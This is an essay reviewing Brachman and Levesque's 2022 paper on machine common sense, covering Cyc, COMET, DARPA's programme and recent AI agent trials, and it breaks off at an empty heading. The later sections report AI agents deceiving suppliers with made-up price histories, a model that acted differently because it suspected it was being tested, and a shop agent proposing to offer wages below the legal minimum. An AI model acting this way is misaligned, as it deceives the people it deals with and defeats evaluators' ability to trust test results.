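# Brachman and Levesque's "Toward a New Science of Common Sense" (AAAI 2022)

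## The paper and the gap it found in earlier AI research

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2022), by Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque, is a five-page position paper on artificial intelligence (AI). The authors argue that AI researchers had spent more than sixty years on commonsense *knowledge*, the everyday facts and rules of thumb that most people know, such as that dropped objects fall. In their view, researchers had hardly studied common *sense* itself, the ability to use ordinary experience to get ordinary things done. The authors wanted a science devoted to this ability. The paper contains no experiment, theorem or working system. The authors refer readers to their book *Machines like Us*, which followed three months later, for the details of their proposal.

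Brachman and Levesque presented "Toward a New Science of Common Sense" at the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main yearly meetings, held online from 22 February to 1 March. AAAI listed it among ten "Blue Sky" talks in a track for broad talks by well-established researchers. The Computing Community Consortium, which sponsored the Blue Sky competition, gave its three prizes to other papers. The talk was a 20-minute recording followed by five minutes of text chat. In the programme of AAAI's *Senior Members Track* (2022), it shared a session with a prize-winning older paper about the robot car that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles.

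Brachman and Levesque come from the tradition they criticise, knowledge representation, the branch of AI that writes knowledge down as symbols a program can reason with. In the 1980s they showed that a small gain in what a representation language can express may make reasoning in it impractically slow, a trade-off that matters for Cyc, the largest project they discuss. Levesque later devised the Winograd schema test, in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. If police arrest protestors "because they feared violence", "they" are the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the protestors. Grammar alone can't settle which is meant, so the test's designers expected that only a system with commonsense reasoning could pass. Programs came to solve the schemas anyway, and a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM conceded that commonsense reasoning had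 not been necessary. Levesque had therefore seen at first hand that success on isolated examples may prove little.

### Expertise and brittleness

Brachman and Levesque blame AI's failures of common sense on its focus on expertise, by which they mean any skill within a narrow domain, whether a programmer wrote it as rules or a neural network learned it from data. The classic example is expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s and used hundreds of if-then rules taken from specialists for tasks such as diagnosing blood infections. These programs did well inside their domain but failed absurdly just outside it, which AI researchers call brittleness.

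In *Common Sense Reasoning*, Cyc developers Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) retell two stock examples. In one, a program approves a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed twenty years in the same job. In the other, a skin-disease program diagnoses measles after a user describes a 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots on its body and no more of them on the trunk than elsewhere.

The same point applies to newer systems, as chess and self-driving cars show. A chess program can beat any human without ever facing an unforeseen kind of situation, because the rules of the game fix in advance everything that can happen on the board. No set of rules does this for driving. The paper cites a magazine review from March 2021 that called Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" beta "laughably bad", and also the well-known finding that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural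 network misclassify it. On this account, learning from data widens the range of situations a system can handle but gives it nothing to fall back on outside that range, where people would use their general experience.

This causal explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. There is also an obvious possible exception, since a system might learn from data so broad that its domain becomes everyday life as a whole. Brachman and Levesque doubted that this had happened. Arguably, they wrote, no AI system with "a serious amount of general common sense" had ever emerged, and AI still could not deal with the unpredictable open world. They were writing in early 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, and the language model they considered was GPT-3, from 2020, so their judgment can't be applied to later systems.

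### McCarthy's programme and the formal theories

If brittleness comes from a lack of common sense, what happened to the researchers who had been working on common sense all along? Their work began with John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), which proposed an "advice taker", a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and that people could improve just by telling it things. He counted a program as having common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it knew and what people told it.

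His worked example is a man at his desk who wants to go to the airport. The program stores where things are:

`at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)`, `at(airport, county)`

It also stores that home is walkable and the county drivable, and it has general rules for getting around. If two places lie within a walkable area and the man is at one of them, he can walk to the other. Driving works the same way, except that the car must be at the starting point and the man must be at the car. The program deduces from these premises that he can walk from the desk to the car, that he will then be at the car, that he can drive from home to the airport, and that doing both in that order will get him there. Another premise, `want(at(I, airport))`, sets the goal. The last rule takes a wanted outcome and a plan that achieves it, and concludes that the first step of the plan should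 be done. The deduction ends in a command, `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, which the program carries out.

McCarthy's successors mostly worked on what the premises should be. Patrick Hayes wrote axioms for the everyday behaviour of liquids, Jerry Hobbs co-edited a volume of such theories in 1985, and Ernest Davis wrote a textbook on them in 1990. Raymond Reiter dealt with change, which the airport example does not address. McCarthy's premises do not imply that the car is still at home after the man has walked to it. Reiter wrote one axiom for each property that actions can affect. For example, the car is at home after an action if the action brought it there, or if it was already there and the action did not take it away.

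In all of this work the stored items are logical sentences, and conclusions follow by deduction. Brachman and Levesque object that it leaves out everything around the deduction. They complain of "isolated islands of inference", each worked out on its own examples, with no account of when a system in operation would need one of them. The specialists' own descriptions largely support this. Davis and Marcus, in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that the paper cites, called progress "frustratingly slow" and identified four areas of substantial success. Davis (2012), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, defined common sense as the knowledge every schoolchild has plus the methods for drawing obvious inferences from it. Davis added that a system must use its knowledge effectively to act sensibly, but did not include effective use in the definition.

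This criticism applies less to McCarthy himself than to his followers. His program, the advice taker, has a goal, a routine that observes where its user is, and deductions that end in action. He also wrote that any intelligence it had would lie in its procedures for choosing which premises to reason from, and that it should never try to reason from everything it knew at once. This is very close to the problem Brachman and Levesque want the field to study. McCarthy sketched how the program might choose its premises and left the full treatment to another paper. The gap seems to have opened later, when researchers built a field around the premises but not around how to choose them.

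### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought that the main obstacle was a shortage of knowledge. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter commonsense facts and rules into a computer by hand. Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe the procedure in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. A Cyc employee takes a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" and asks what a reader must know to see that the head is the horse's, which is that horses have heads and barns do not. The employee then generalises the rule as far as it stays true by default (animals have heads) and writes it in Cyc's logical language. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, reports more than 25 million rules and assertions in its *Technology Overview* (2021). Lenat and Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years.

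In one example, Cyc is asked whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that daughters are children, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of loved ones make people happy, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction. Because every rule has exceptions, Cyc treats the result as an argument rather than a proof, and it collects arguments on both sides before settling on an answer. It prefers more specific arguments. For example, Fred is a Spaniard, which suggests that he speaks Spanish at home. But he lives in Vitoria, and Cyc has a rule that most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, so it concludes that Fred speaks Basque.

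Cyc's language is about as expressive as English and, because of the trade-off from the 1980s, general-purpose deduction in it is far too slow. Cyc's engineers got round this with special-purpose reasoning modules, 20 of them in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One module works out every chain of "is located in" facts ahead of time, so that Cyc can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc also interrupts any module that exceeds its time budget. The general theorem prover, meant as a last resort, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team quietly switched it off around 2013.

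Brachman and Levesque revised their treatment of Cyc between the preprints of 23 December 2021 and 6 February 2022. The later version is fairer, crediting Cyc with more than 1,100 reasoning modules and including newer projects on machine common sense. The modules make Cyc more than a collection of facts. The remaining criticism is that Cyc, despite its elaborate means of reaching conclusions, has no life in which those conclusions would matter.

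This seems right as a description of the system Lenat's team built, and the team's own statements support it. In *Enabling Agents to Work Together*, published ten years into the project, R. V. Guha and Lenat described Cyc as a test of the hypothesis that lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, and called the architecture of such a system "relatively unimportant". Nearly thirty years later, Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc mostly "is asked questions" rather than pondering.

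The paper's account of Cyc is less fair as a description of the team's aims. According to Panton and colleagues, Lenat set out in 1984 to build a single intelligent agent. Their 2006 article describes plans for an assistant that would recognise what a researcher was doing, predict the next tasks and carry some of them out unasked. Cycorp also lists reasoning about Cyc's own reasoning among the problems it had to solve, and a time budget is a crude way of deciding when to stop reasoning. The Cyc team saw the problem of how to use knowledge, but treated it as engineering to be done once the knowledge was in place.

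Cyc is an unclear test of Brachman and Levesque's thesis that commonsense fragments, in whatever number, don't add up to common sense, because nobody outside Cycorp ever measured how well the system worked. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, reported that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", but showed that they had little evidence for this. Cycorp had published very few examples of what the system could do, most of them simple inferences about categories, yet its customers had kept paying for thirty years. Davis suspected that having enough rules was easier than keeping the wrong ones from interfering. If so, Cyc would support the 2022 diagnosis. On the published evidence, though, Cyc may just as well have fallen short because it still contained too little knowledge.

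### Frames, scripts and COMET

Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank started from larger units than single sentences. Minsky's *frame*, from the 1970s, is a data structure for a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. The party frame has slots for the guests, the cake and the presents, and default values that hold until something contradicts them. Schank and Robert Abelson's *script* (1977) adds an order of events. In the restaurant script a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves, so a program that reads that John ordered lobster and later paid can infer that he ate it. A program using frames or scripts draws conclusions by matching the situation to a stored pattern and filling in what isn't mentioned.

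Brachman and Levesque see this work, too, as a contribution to commonsense knowledge that left common sense as a whole unexamined. That criticism is fair for scripts, because a script handles the routine visit and common sense is most useful when the visit stops being routine. Schank saw this as well, and his *Dynamic Memory* (1982), which is in the paper's bibliography, is about what happens when expectations fail. In his best-known example, a man complains that his wife never cooks his steak rare enough, which reminds a friend of a barber in England who, decades earlier, would not cut the friend's hair short enough. Schank's explanation was that people index memories by the way an expectation failed, so a new failure calls up an old one with the same structure even when the subjects have nothing in common. This is a theory of how experience comes to bear on a new situation, so the claim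 that the field had *never* looked at common sense as a whole is too strong. Schank's group did not, however, have a working system of any breadth. Their programs could read short stories about people with goals but did not have goals of their own.

The most recent system in the paper's history is COMET (2019), a neural network trained on a collection of commonsense statements. Given an event and a type of question, such as why someone would do this, it generates a short answer, even for events that are not in the collection. Brachman and Levesque remark that this still only enlarges the stock of knowledge. They have a point, since COMET, like Cyc, only responds to queries. But a system that produces a fitting answer for an unfamiliar event is already applying some knowledge to a new case, so their distinction between the stock of knowledge and its use is less sharp for COMET than for Cyc.

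In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, published the same spring, Yejin Choi (2022), one of COMET's developers, agreed that AI remained "narrow and brittle" because it lacked common sense. However, she partly blamed fundamental limitations of logic itself and favoured natural language for modelling intuitive reasoning, whereas Brachman and Levesque continued to use symbols in their book.

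## What common sense is, and why facts are not enough

By common sense, Brachman and Levesque mean "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" when pursuing goals that are themselves "ordinary" and "practical". They chose the words carefully but leave the explanation to their book, where the wording is "ordinary, everyday, practical goals", with little change in meaning.

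Defining common sense as an *ability* means that it is something an agent can do, so we should judge it by the agent's behaviour. Davis's definition instead describes what an agent needs in order to have that ability.

*Effective* is a fairly modest standard. In TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, Brachman says that people planning or solving everyday problems make mistakes but are "reasonably right almost all the time". The word also implies speed. According to the book, anything that takes "a sizable amount of mental effort" is no longer common sense. Rationality is different because, as the computer scientist Henry Kautz notes in a review of the book, there is no limit on how complex the task is or how much reasoning it takes.

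*Experiential* knowledge is what people pick up by living, such as that things fall over when pushed. The word seems to describe a kind of knowledge, however a machine acquires it, since Brachman, interviewed in TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem*, leaves open whether engineers should enter the knowledge in advance or have the machine learn it. A stricter reading would exclude any system whose programmers typed its knowledge in. The choice of reading also matters for language models, which learn about dropped cups from text rather than by dropping them.

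*Practical* goals are things like getting home or making dinner. According to the book, even chess calls for common sense when it is played in the real world, where, for example, a player may faint or a fire alarm may go off.

The definition is hard to turn into an experiment. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, adopted it as an end goal but called it ambitious and tested something narrower. They asked versions of GPT-3 yes-or-no questions about physical facts, such as whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil. That was a reasonable choice for one study, but it shifts the focus from using knowledge to having it, which Brachman and Levesque complain about.

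### The argument against more facts

Brachman and Levesque start from how people ordinarily talk about common sense. Someone who says "use a little common sense here" wants the other person to use what they already know to decide what to do next or to interpret something unexpected. Being good at quiz questions about obvious facts, such as whether a wheelbarrow or a grizzly bear weighs more, would not satisfy the request.

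A system can store the relevant facts and draw the right conclusions from them without acting on either. Brachman and Levesque call such a system a "fact calculator". A user enters some axioms, presses a button marked "INFER" and reads the result. Only the user knows the situation, goal and history that make the result worth having.

Brachman and Levesque use the example of a 2019 article by Lenat, *What AI Can Learn from Romeo & Juliet*, which centers on complex inferences that Cyc could make about the play. The play suits the purpose because its plot depends on who knows what. Romeo kills himself because he doesn't know that Juliet has only taken a sleeping potion. But Lenat supplied the questions and decided what Cyc should do with them, and Cyc had no use for the answers, whereas a friend of Romeo's with the same information would have run to the tomb.

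If a system can have the facts and make the inferences but still lack common sense, then more facts can't be enough, because they only give it more to calculate with.

A system needs a mechanism for calling up facts at the right moment, even if engineers also write down when each fact matters. They could add a rule that a traffic light which stays red for several minutes may be broken, but the system would still have to call up that rule when it applied. A further rule about when to do so would have the same problem. So the argument seems sound as long as the conclusion is only that facts are insufficient.

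"Toward a New Science of Common Sense" does not show that the missing part, which puts knowledge to use, is hard to build. Given enough knowledge, a simple loop that takes a goal, picks an action and checks the result might be enough. Cyc's developers were betting on something like this when they put the knowledge first, and language models equipped with tools now offer a way to test whether they were right.

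### From routine to common sense to analysis

Brachman and Levesque say that people spend most of the day on routines, such as brushing teeth, walking the dog or driving to work, and turn first to common sense when something unusual interrupts one. The person looks for a past experience that is close enough to explain the event or suggest a next step, adapts it quickly and carries on. If nothing comes to mind, or the suggestion fails, the person switches to slower, more deliberate analysis. Trying common sense first means that people rarely need this more demanding kind of thinking.

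The book gives a good everyday example, which Kautz retells. A driver on the way to a shop stops at a red light without thinking. Five minutes later the light is still red, and the driver's usual routine doesn't cover what to do next. The driver knows from experience that machines break, and concludes that the light is probably broken. The driver then makes a U-turn and crosses at the next intersection.

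Now suppose it is the Fourth of July and the driver can hear a marching band. The driver draws on a different experience and realizes that the street is probably closed for a parade and that the next intersection may be no better. The driver looks for a route that does not cross the parade or, failing that, goes to a similar shop on the near side. All this takes a few seconds. The driver has to pull over, study a map and work out a route street by street only if every such idea fails.

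The hard part is getting "parade" to come to mind at all. Kautz objects that any observation has an unlimited number of possible explanations, so a system needs some general way to pick the most likely one. Brachman and Levesque concede that earlier AI work had not addressed how common sense selects which knowledge to use. Their sequence describes the problem but does not yet solve it.

Novelty alone can't be what interrupts a routine and triggers common sense. Brachman retold to TechTarget Levesque's example of a squirrel standing at the roadside with a thimble in its paws. A driver has probably never seen this before, but a sensible one keeps going. The driver has to judge whether the novelty matters, and that judgment already seems to involve common sense. Brachman also told TechTalks that common sense lets people stop themselves when they are about to do something absurd, which can happen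 when nothing unusual has occurred. Common sense therefore seems more likely to monitor routines all along than to start only when one fails.

### Between intuition and analysis

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes System 1, which is fast and automatic and handles tasks like recognising a face, from System 2, which is slow and methodical and handles tasks like planning a six-week trip. Brachman and Levesque think common sense fits neither, because it takes some active thought to break out of a routine, but common sense is too quick and shallow for System 2. In their book, they call it "reflexive thinking", with equal weight on both words.

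Kenneth Hammond instead put intuition and analysis at opposite ends of a continuum. He called the mixture in the middle "quasi-rationality" and identified it with common sense. Brachman sided with Hammond in the TechTarget interview, describing common sense as a mix of intuition and analysis.

The idea of a continuum is hard to reconcile with the sequence from routine to common sense to analysis. If thinking varies only in how much deliberation it involves, there is no point where common sense ends and analysis begins. An engineer would then build a system that adjusts how much it deliberates, whereas the sequence calls for one that switches between distinct modes. Brachman and Levesque draw on both ideas without choosing between them. The 1987 study they cite by Hammond's group is about expert judgment, so it is at best indirect evidence about everyday thinking.

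How one pictures thinking affects what one thinks AI is missing. In the *Romeo and Juliet* article, Lenat used Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking to argue that neural networks have only the fast kind and lack the slow kind, which weighs arguments for and against. On that view, the remedy is to add a slow reasoner to a fast recogniser. Brachman and Levesque would expect this combination still to lack common sense, which they place between fast and slow thinking.

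### Everyday questions that language models get wrong

Many language models can now reason at length before answering, which allows a rough test of that expectation. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions that should be trivial for people, five in each of 20 categories, and gave them to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. One question is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a rental car. Another is whether someone whose internet is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. In each case, a familiar association (short distances are for walking) suggests an answer that would not achieve the goal.

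The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3%, while GPT-4o and its smaller version both scored 39.7%. Tang ran two models both with and without extended thinking, which added only about three points to each. It seemed to help in some categories and hurt in others, but each category had only five questions, so a single answer changes a category's score by 20 points. The overall result weakly supports the view that slow reasoning is no substitute for common sense.

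Questions with an unstated physical constraint, like the one about the rental car, were among the hardest. The models averaged 40% on them. The two oldest models got none right, while the other six averaged about 53%, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking reached 73%.

Tang's explanation is close to that of Brachman and Levesque. Tang argues that the models contain the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, but fail to activate that knowledge when a question requires it. This is an inference, because BrainBench doesn't test for the knowledge separately, but Tang's other results make it more plausible. The best model answered 74% of the questions correctly on every attempt, which is lower than its overall score, so it answered some questions correctly only some of the time. A model that sometimes gives the right answer for the right reason presumably has the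 knowledge it needs. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored six points higher in Chinese than in English on the same questions, although translating them adds no facts.

Tang had no human baseline, and some of the questions are close to riddles, so nobody knows how far below a typical person's score 80% is. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since March 2026, so BrainBench is better evidence of how models failed then than of how often they fail now.

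The rental car question also shows a gap in the account of when common sense comes into play. Returning a car and walking across the street are both routine, so nothing about the question looks unusual. A system that used common sense only after detecting an anomaly would walk to the agency without the car and detect the problem only after it arrived.

### Agents with goals, memory and tools

BrainBench tests everyday knowledge without requiring any action. ARC-AGI-3 does nearly the reverse. It consists of small game-like environments with no instructions, where the player has to discover the goal and how to reach it by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz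 quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the score on the standard setup was 70.3%.

Even the lower figure is a very large rise in eight months, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems can't handle unfamiliar situations. But the environments are abstract puzzles that require little everyday knowledge, so success in them meets only part of the definition.

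Running a shop requires both everyday knowledge and action. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. As Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes, the agent could search the web, order stock, set prices, talk to customers and keep notes. It was more than a "fact calculator" because it had a goal (to run the shop at a profit), had a history in its notes, and acted on its conclusions about prices by changing them. Anthropic gave the agent its goal, much as employers give most shop assistants theirs. The goal fits the definition even if the agent had no stake in it, because the definition requires only ordinary, practical goals.

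The agent nevertheless failed to act on what it knew. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed, announced that it would eliminate discount codes, and was offering them again within days. It also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. Levesque describes this kind of failure in TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*. He says that knowing the right things and reciting them when asked is not enough, because the principles have to "actually guide the behavior in the right way".

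It's unclear why the agent went back to discounts. Anthropic reports that learning and memory were substantial problems, so the agent may have forgotten the decision. Anthropic also suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to please. In that case, the agent was pursuing the wrong goal effectively, which is a different fault from failing to use what it knew.

In the second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). One of the most useful changes was making the agent follow a procedure that required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. This supports Brachman and Levesque fairly directly, because much of the improvement came from people deciding for the agent when it should look up available information.

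The procedures did not cover everything. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment, then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for less than the legal minimum wage. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal, who tried out the shop in their newsroom, talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

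Later models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers who may cheat or go out of business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the leader in September, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average balance of $15,515. That is well short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs calculates a good strategy would earn. The three models in the September report also deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, made up price histories to bargain with. This was dishonest, but it used everyday knowledge about bargaining to reach a practical goal.

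Knowledge can also make an agent perform worse. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper behind the simulation and suspected that it was taking a test. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model took it for a trap, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it finished twelfth. The suspicion was partly correct, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. The model was using background knowledge to interpret unexpected events, as Brachman and Levesque ask, but it made less money as a result. Their definition therefore depends heavily on the requirement that the use of knowledge be *effective*.

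Results with real customers are poorer so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent and run their own businesses. The businesses on display are losing money, and each has made at most a handful of sales, with several making none. One that sells same-day funeral programmes had made two sales and was down $503. Many new businesses started by people also lose money, so without a human comparison it is hard to say how much of this comes from a lack of common sense.

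More facts would have helped AI agents in at least one trial. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a five-minute chat with each about what they liked to read. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. When an agent had to guess which of two books its owner would prefer, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

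## The research agenda and what has come of it

Brachman and Levesque divide their proposed science into five areas: commonsense knowledge, commonsense reasoning, cognitive architecture (the overall design that determines when an agent perceives, remembers, reasons and acts), learning, and explanation together with advice-taking. They also list eight core research questions, which only roughly match these areas. Two, what common sense is and how to test for it, concern the whole subject, and the other six cover knowledge, reasoning, architecture and learning. None covers explanation or advice-taking, although that area includes the paper's strongest practical demand, that nobody should deploy an autonomous system without common sense.

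### Knowledge and reasoning

Brachman and Levesque's questions about knowledge are how an agent stores its experiences so that the right one comes to mind later, what role analogy plays in this, and how the agent comes to see one thing as another. Suppose a driver at a light that has been red for five minutes remembers a vending machine that took a coin and did nothing. An answer would have to specify what the driver remembered about the vending machine, since a traffic light doesn't look like one or take coins. One candidate is Schank's idea that people file memories by the expectation that failed, because both machines failed to do what they normally do next.

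Brachman and Levesque also ask which basic categories engineers must build in, and whether physical things need special treatment. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, illustrate the difficulty. "The bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol" use the same verb, but a person can pour the wine out of the bottle and can't pour the alcohol out of the wine. People usually use context to tell such senses apart, and current formal theories offer no similar mechanism.

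The article came out of a 2025 workshop at which more than 50 researchers discussed an open successor to Cyc. They want to store each piece of knowledge with its source and the context in which it holds, in modules that an engineer could install as easily as a software library. This would improve on Cyc, most of which is closed to outsiders. But an engineer would still choose the modules for each application, whereas Brachman and Levesque want to know how an agent could choose them itself.

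Under reasoning, Brachman and Levesque ask what goes into a chain of commonsense inference and what should come out. They ask how an agent could draw every logical consequence of what it knows fast enough or, if it doesn't draw them all, which ones it skips. A host who hears that a dinner guest is allergic to nuts should conclude that the guest shouldn't eat the almond cake. It also follows logically that the guest is allergic to nuts or the Moon is made of cheese, as do endless similar conclusions. An answer would have to specify which conclusions the host draws unprompted and when the host stops.

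Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality, one of the psychological sources Brachman and Levesque want to build on, could supply a stopping rule, since it describes agents with limited time and information who settle for an option that is good enough. It also bears on their question of how common sense relates to rationality in general. Another of their sources, Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, could supply a mechanism. On this theory, people told that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the knife imagine the table and see that the fork is left of the knife, without applying a general rule about "left of". This is quick, but it can go wrong if the description also fits an arrangement they did not imagine.

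Researchers in knowledge representation have not settled these questions. After a workshop in July 2022, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues reported that the field had no comprehensive account of plausible reasoning (*Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, 2023). They wrote that, after decades of work on sentences such as "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly", researchers arguably still did not know how to reason fully with them.

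### Architecture and learning

Delgrande and colleagues also ask how a system should invoke "shallow" reasoning, as when it meets a tiger, or "deep" reasoning, as when it reflects on the nature of the universe. Brachman and Levesque treat this as a question of architecture, asking what triggers common sense during a routine, what triggers a move to specialised expertise, and what role, if any, metareasoning (reasoning about one's own reasoning) plays. For the driver at the red light, an answer would have to include why the driver stops waiting and starts thinking after five minutes rather than thirty seconds, how many explanations the driver considers, and what makes the driver give up and get out a map.

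Developers of AI agents have since had to decide when an agent should consult which knowledge, mostly without a theory. Anthropic, for example, made its shopkeeping agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request, a hand-made solution to a small part of the problem. Letting a model reason for longer is a more general method, but it produced small gains on BrainBench, which suggests that extra reasoning does not reliably lead the model to retrieve the relevant fact.

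On learning, Brachman and Levesque ask how a machine could acquire general knowledge like that in Cyc, how it could learn to use what it knows, and how learning from language differs from learning from experience. A child who touches a hot pan has to work out whether the lesson applies to this pan, all pans, or anything on a stove, while a child who hears that metal handles get hot already has a general rule but has to recognise when it applies. An answer would have to describe both kinds of learning. Brachman and Levesque also ask whether people can teach common sense after the fact, as some self-help books seem to promise.

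The question about general knowledge already had a partial answer when the paper appeared. Choi describes a method called symbolic knowledge distillation, in which researchers had GPT-3 write a collection of commonsense statements. The collection was larger, better and more diverse than a comparable one written by people. A machine can therefore produce much of what Cyc's staff typed in by hand, though in English rather than logic. The method does not address the separate problem of learning when to use this knowledge.

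### DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

The largest effort related to the agenda began in 2018, before the paper, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a programme with two branches. According to DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* page, one branch was to build systems that learn about objects, agents and places from experience, like a child. The other was to build systems that learn from reading the web, "like a research librarian", and answer questions about everyday matters.

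DARPA planned both the web-reading branch and the childlike branch as computational services that other software would consult. Such a service resembles the fact calculator that Brachman and Levesque criticise, because the goals belong to whoever sends the query. They expected the web-reading branch to have this fault but were more hopeful about the childlike branch, especially the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's attempt to reverse-engineer the core of human common sense.

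The programme's evaluators borrowed their tests from infant psychology, as Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*. Babies look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as an object that vanishes in mid-air. The AI systems watched simulated scenes and, instead of looking longer, gave a signal of surprise. In one task, an object crosses a room, and in the implausible scenes it briefly disappears on the way. The evaluators varied four things independently: whether the scene was plausible, how the object moved (three ways), whether screens hid part of its path, and whether the system had trained on that object. The 24 resulting conditions let them identify what caused a failure.

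On average, the systems judged plausible scenes more accurately when nothing hid the object, and did better when the object moved in a straight line than when someone tossed it. They also leaned towards calling scenes implausible. A single overall score could have hidden this bias, since a system that called every scene implausible would get all the implausible ones right without understanding any of them.

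The evaluators planned to follow these tests with tasks that required action, such as moving to the side of a room where a reward had disappeared behind a screen. Findings from child psychology were a good reason to add these tasks. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a solid obstacle, yet two-year-olds who have to reach for a falling object ignore the obstacle and reach too far along its path. This is close to the distinction between having knowledge and using it, and it suggests that even in people, testing one can't replace testing the other.

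Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, another group in the programme, gave the same tasks to 11-month-old infants and neural networks in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*. The infants expected agents to pursue particular objects rather than places, and to do so efficiently, but the networks did not capture these expectations.

The robots did better. DARPA (2022) reported that a two-legged robot trained only in simulation could walk on a treadmill for several minutes with shifting loads, such as sloshing liquid. Before the training, it fell immediately. A robot hand grasped unfamiliar objects more than 93% of the time, compared with 78% for existing methods. Keeping one's balance is closer to a reflex than to using experience to decide what to do, though DARPA called the walking robot's new skills "commonsense behaviors". These results help an agent control its body more than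 they help build the architecture that Brachman and Levesque ask for.

All of these findings are about separate abilities. The programme was due to end in 2024. In *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, Moore later announced a "post-mortem" talk on the weaknesses in AI that the programme had exposed. The abstract does not name those weaknesses, so there is little public evidence of how far the programme got as a whole.

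### Choi's language-based programme

Choi, who led the commonsense project Mosaic at the Allen Institute for AI, proposed a different route. Her argument starts from a drawing of two monsters running through a tunnel. People see at once that one is chasing the other and that the one in front is afraid, although the two faces are identical. They do not first consider and reject the idea that the monsters are running backwards. They easily drop their conclusions if they learn that the monsters are practising a dance.

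Choi thinks formal logic handles intuitive reasoning badly, because logic is meant to produce conclusions that must be true and intuitive guesses go beyond the evidence. Logic also requires people to specify the concepts and rules in advance, which nobody has managed on the scale of everyday life. Adding probabilities lets a system draw tentative conclusions but does not supply the missing concepts. Choi wants systems to generate their conclusions word by word in ordinary language, because it can already describe almost any situation.

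The main example is COMET, which was trained on 1.3 million commonsense rules and facts, none of them about stacking kindling. Given the sentence "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", COMET produced the answers that Gary wanted to start a fire and had probably needed to get a lighter first. Choi counts both answers as correct, but someone with matches has no obvious need for a lighter. This small mistake is the kind that interests Brachman and Levesque, because the answer about the lighter does not reflect what matches are for.

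Choi also denies a clear boundary between knowledge and reasoning, since people memorise the inferences they make often. If so, the first two areas of the agenda are one. Choi's choice of medium has been more successful so far. The systems that now run shops and hold conversations are language models, and none of the logic-based projects has come close to their breadth. But Choi says little about goals or about when an agent should start and stop reasoning. The essay's list of open problems, which includes analogy and lifelong learning, overlaps with the agenda. The two programmes disagree about how to represent knowledge, and neither has settled the questions about architecture.

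### How to test for common sense

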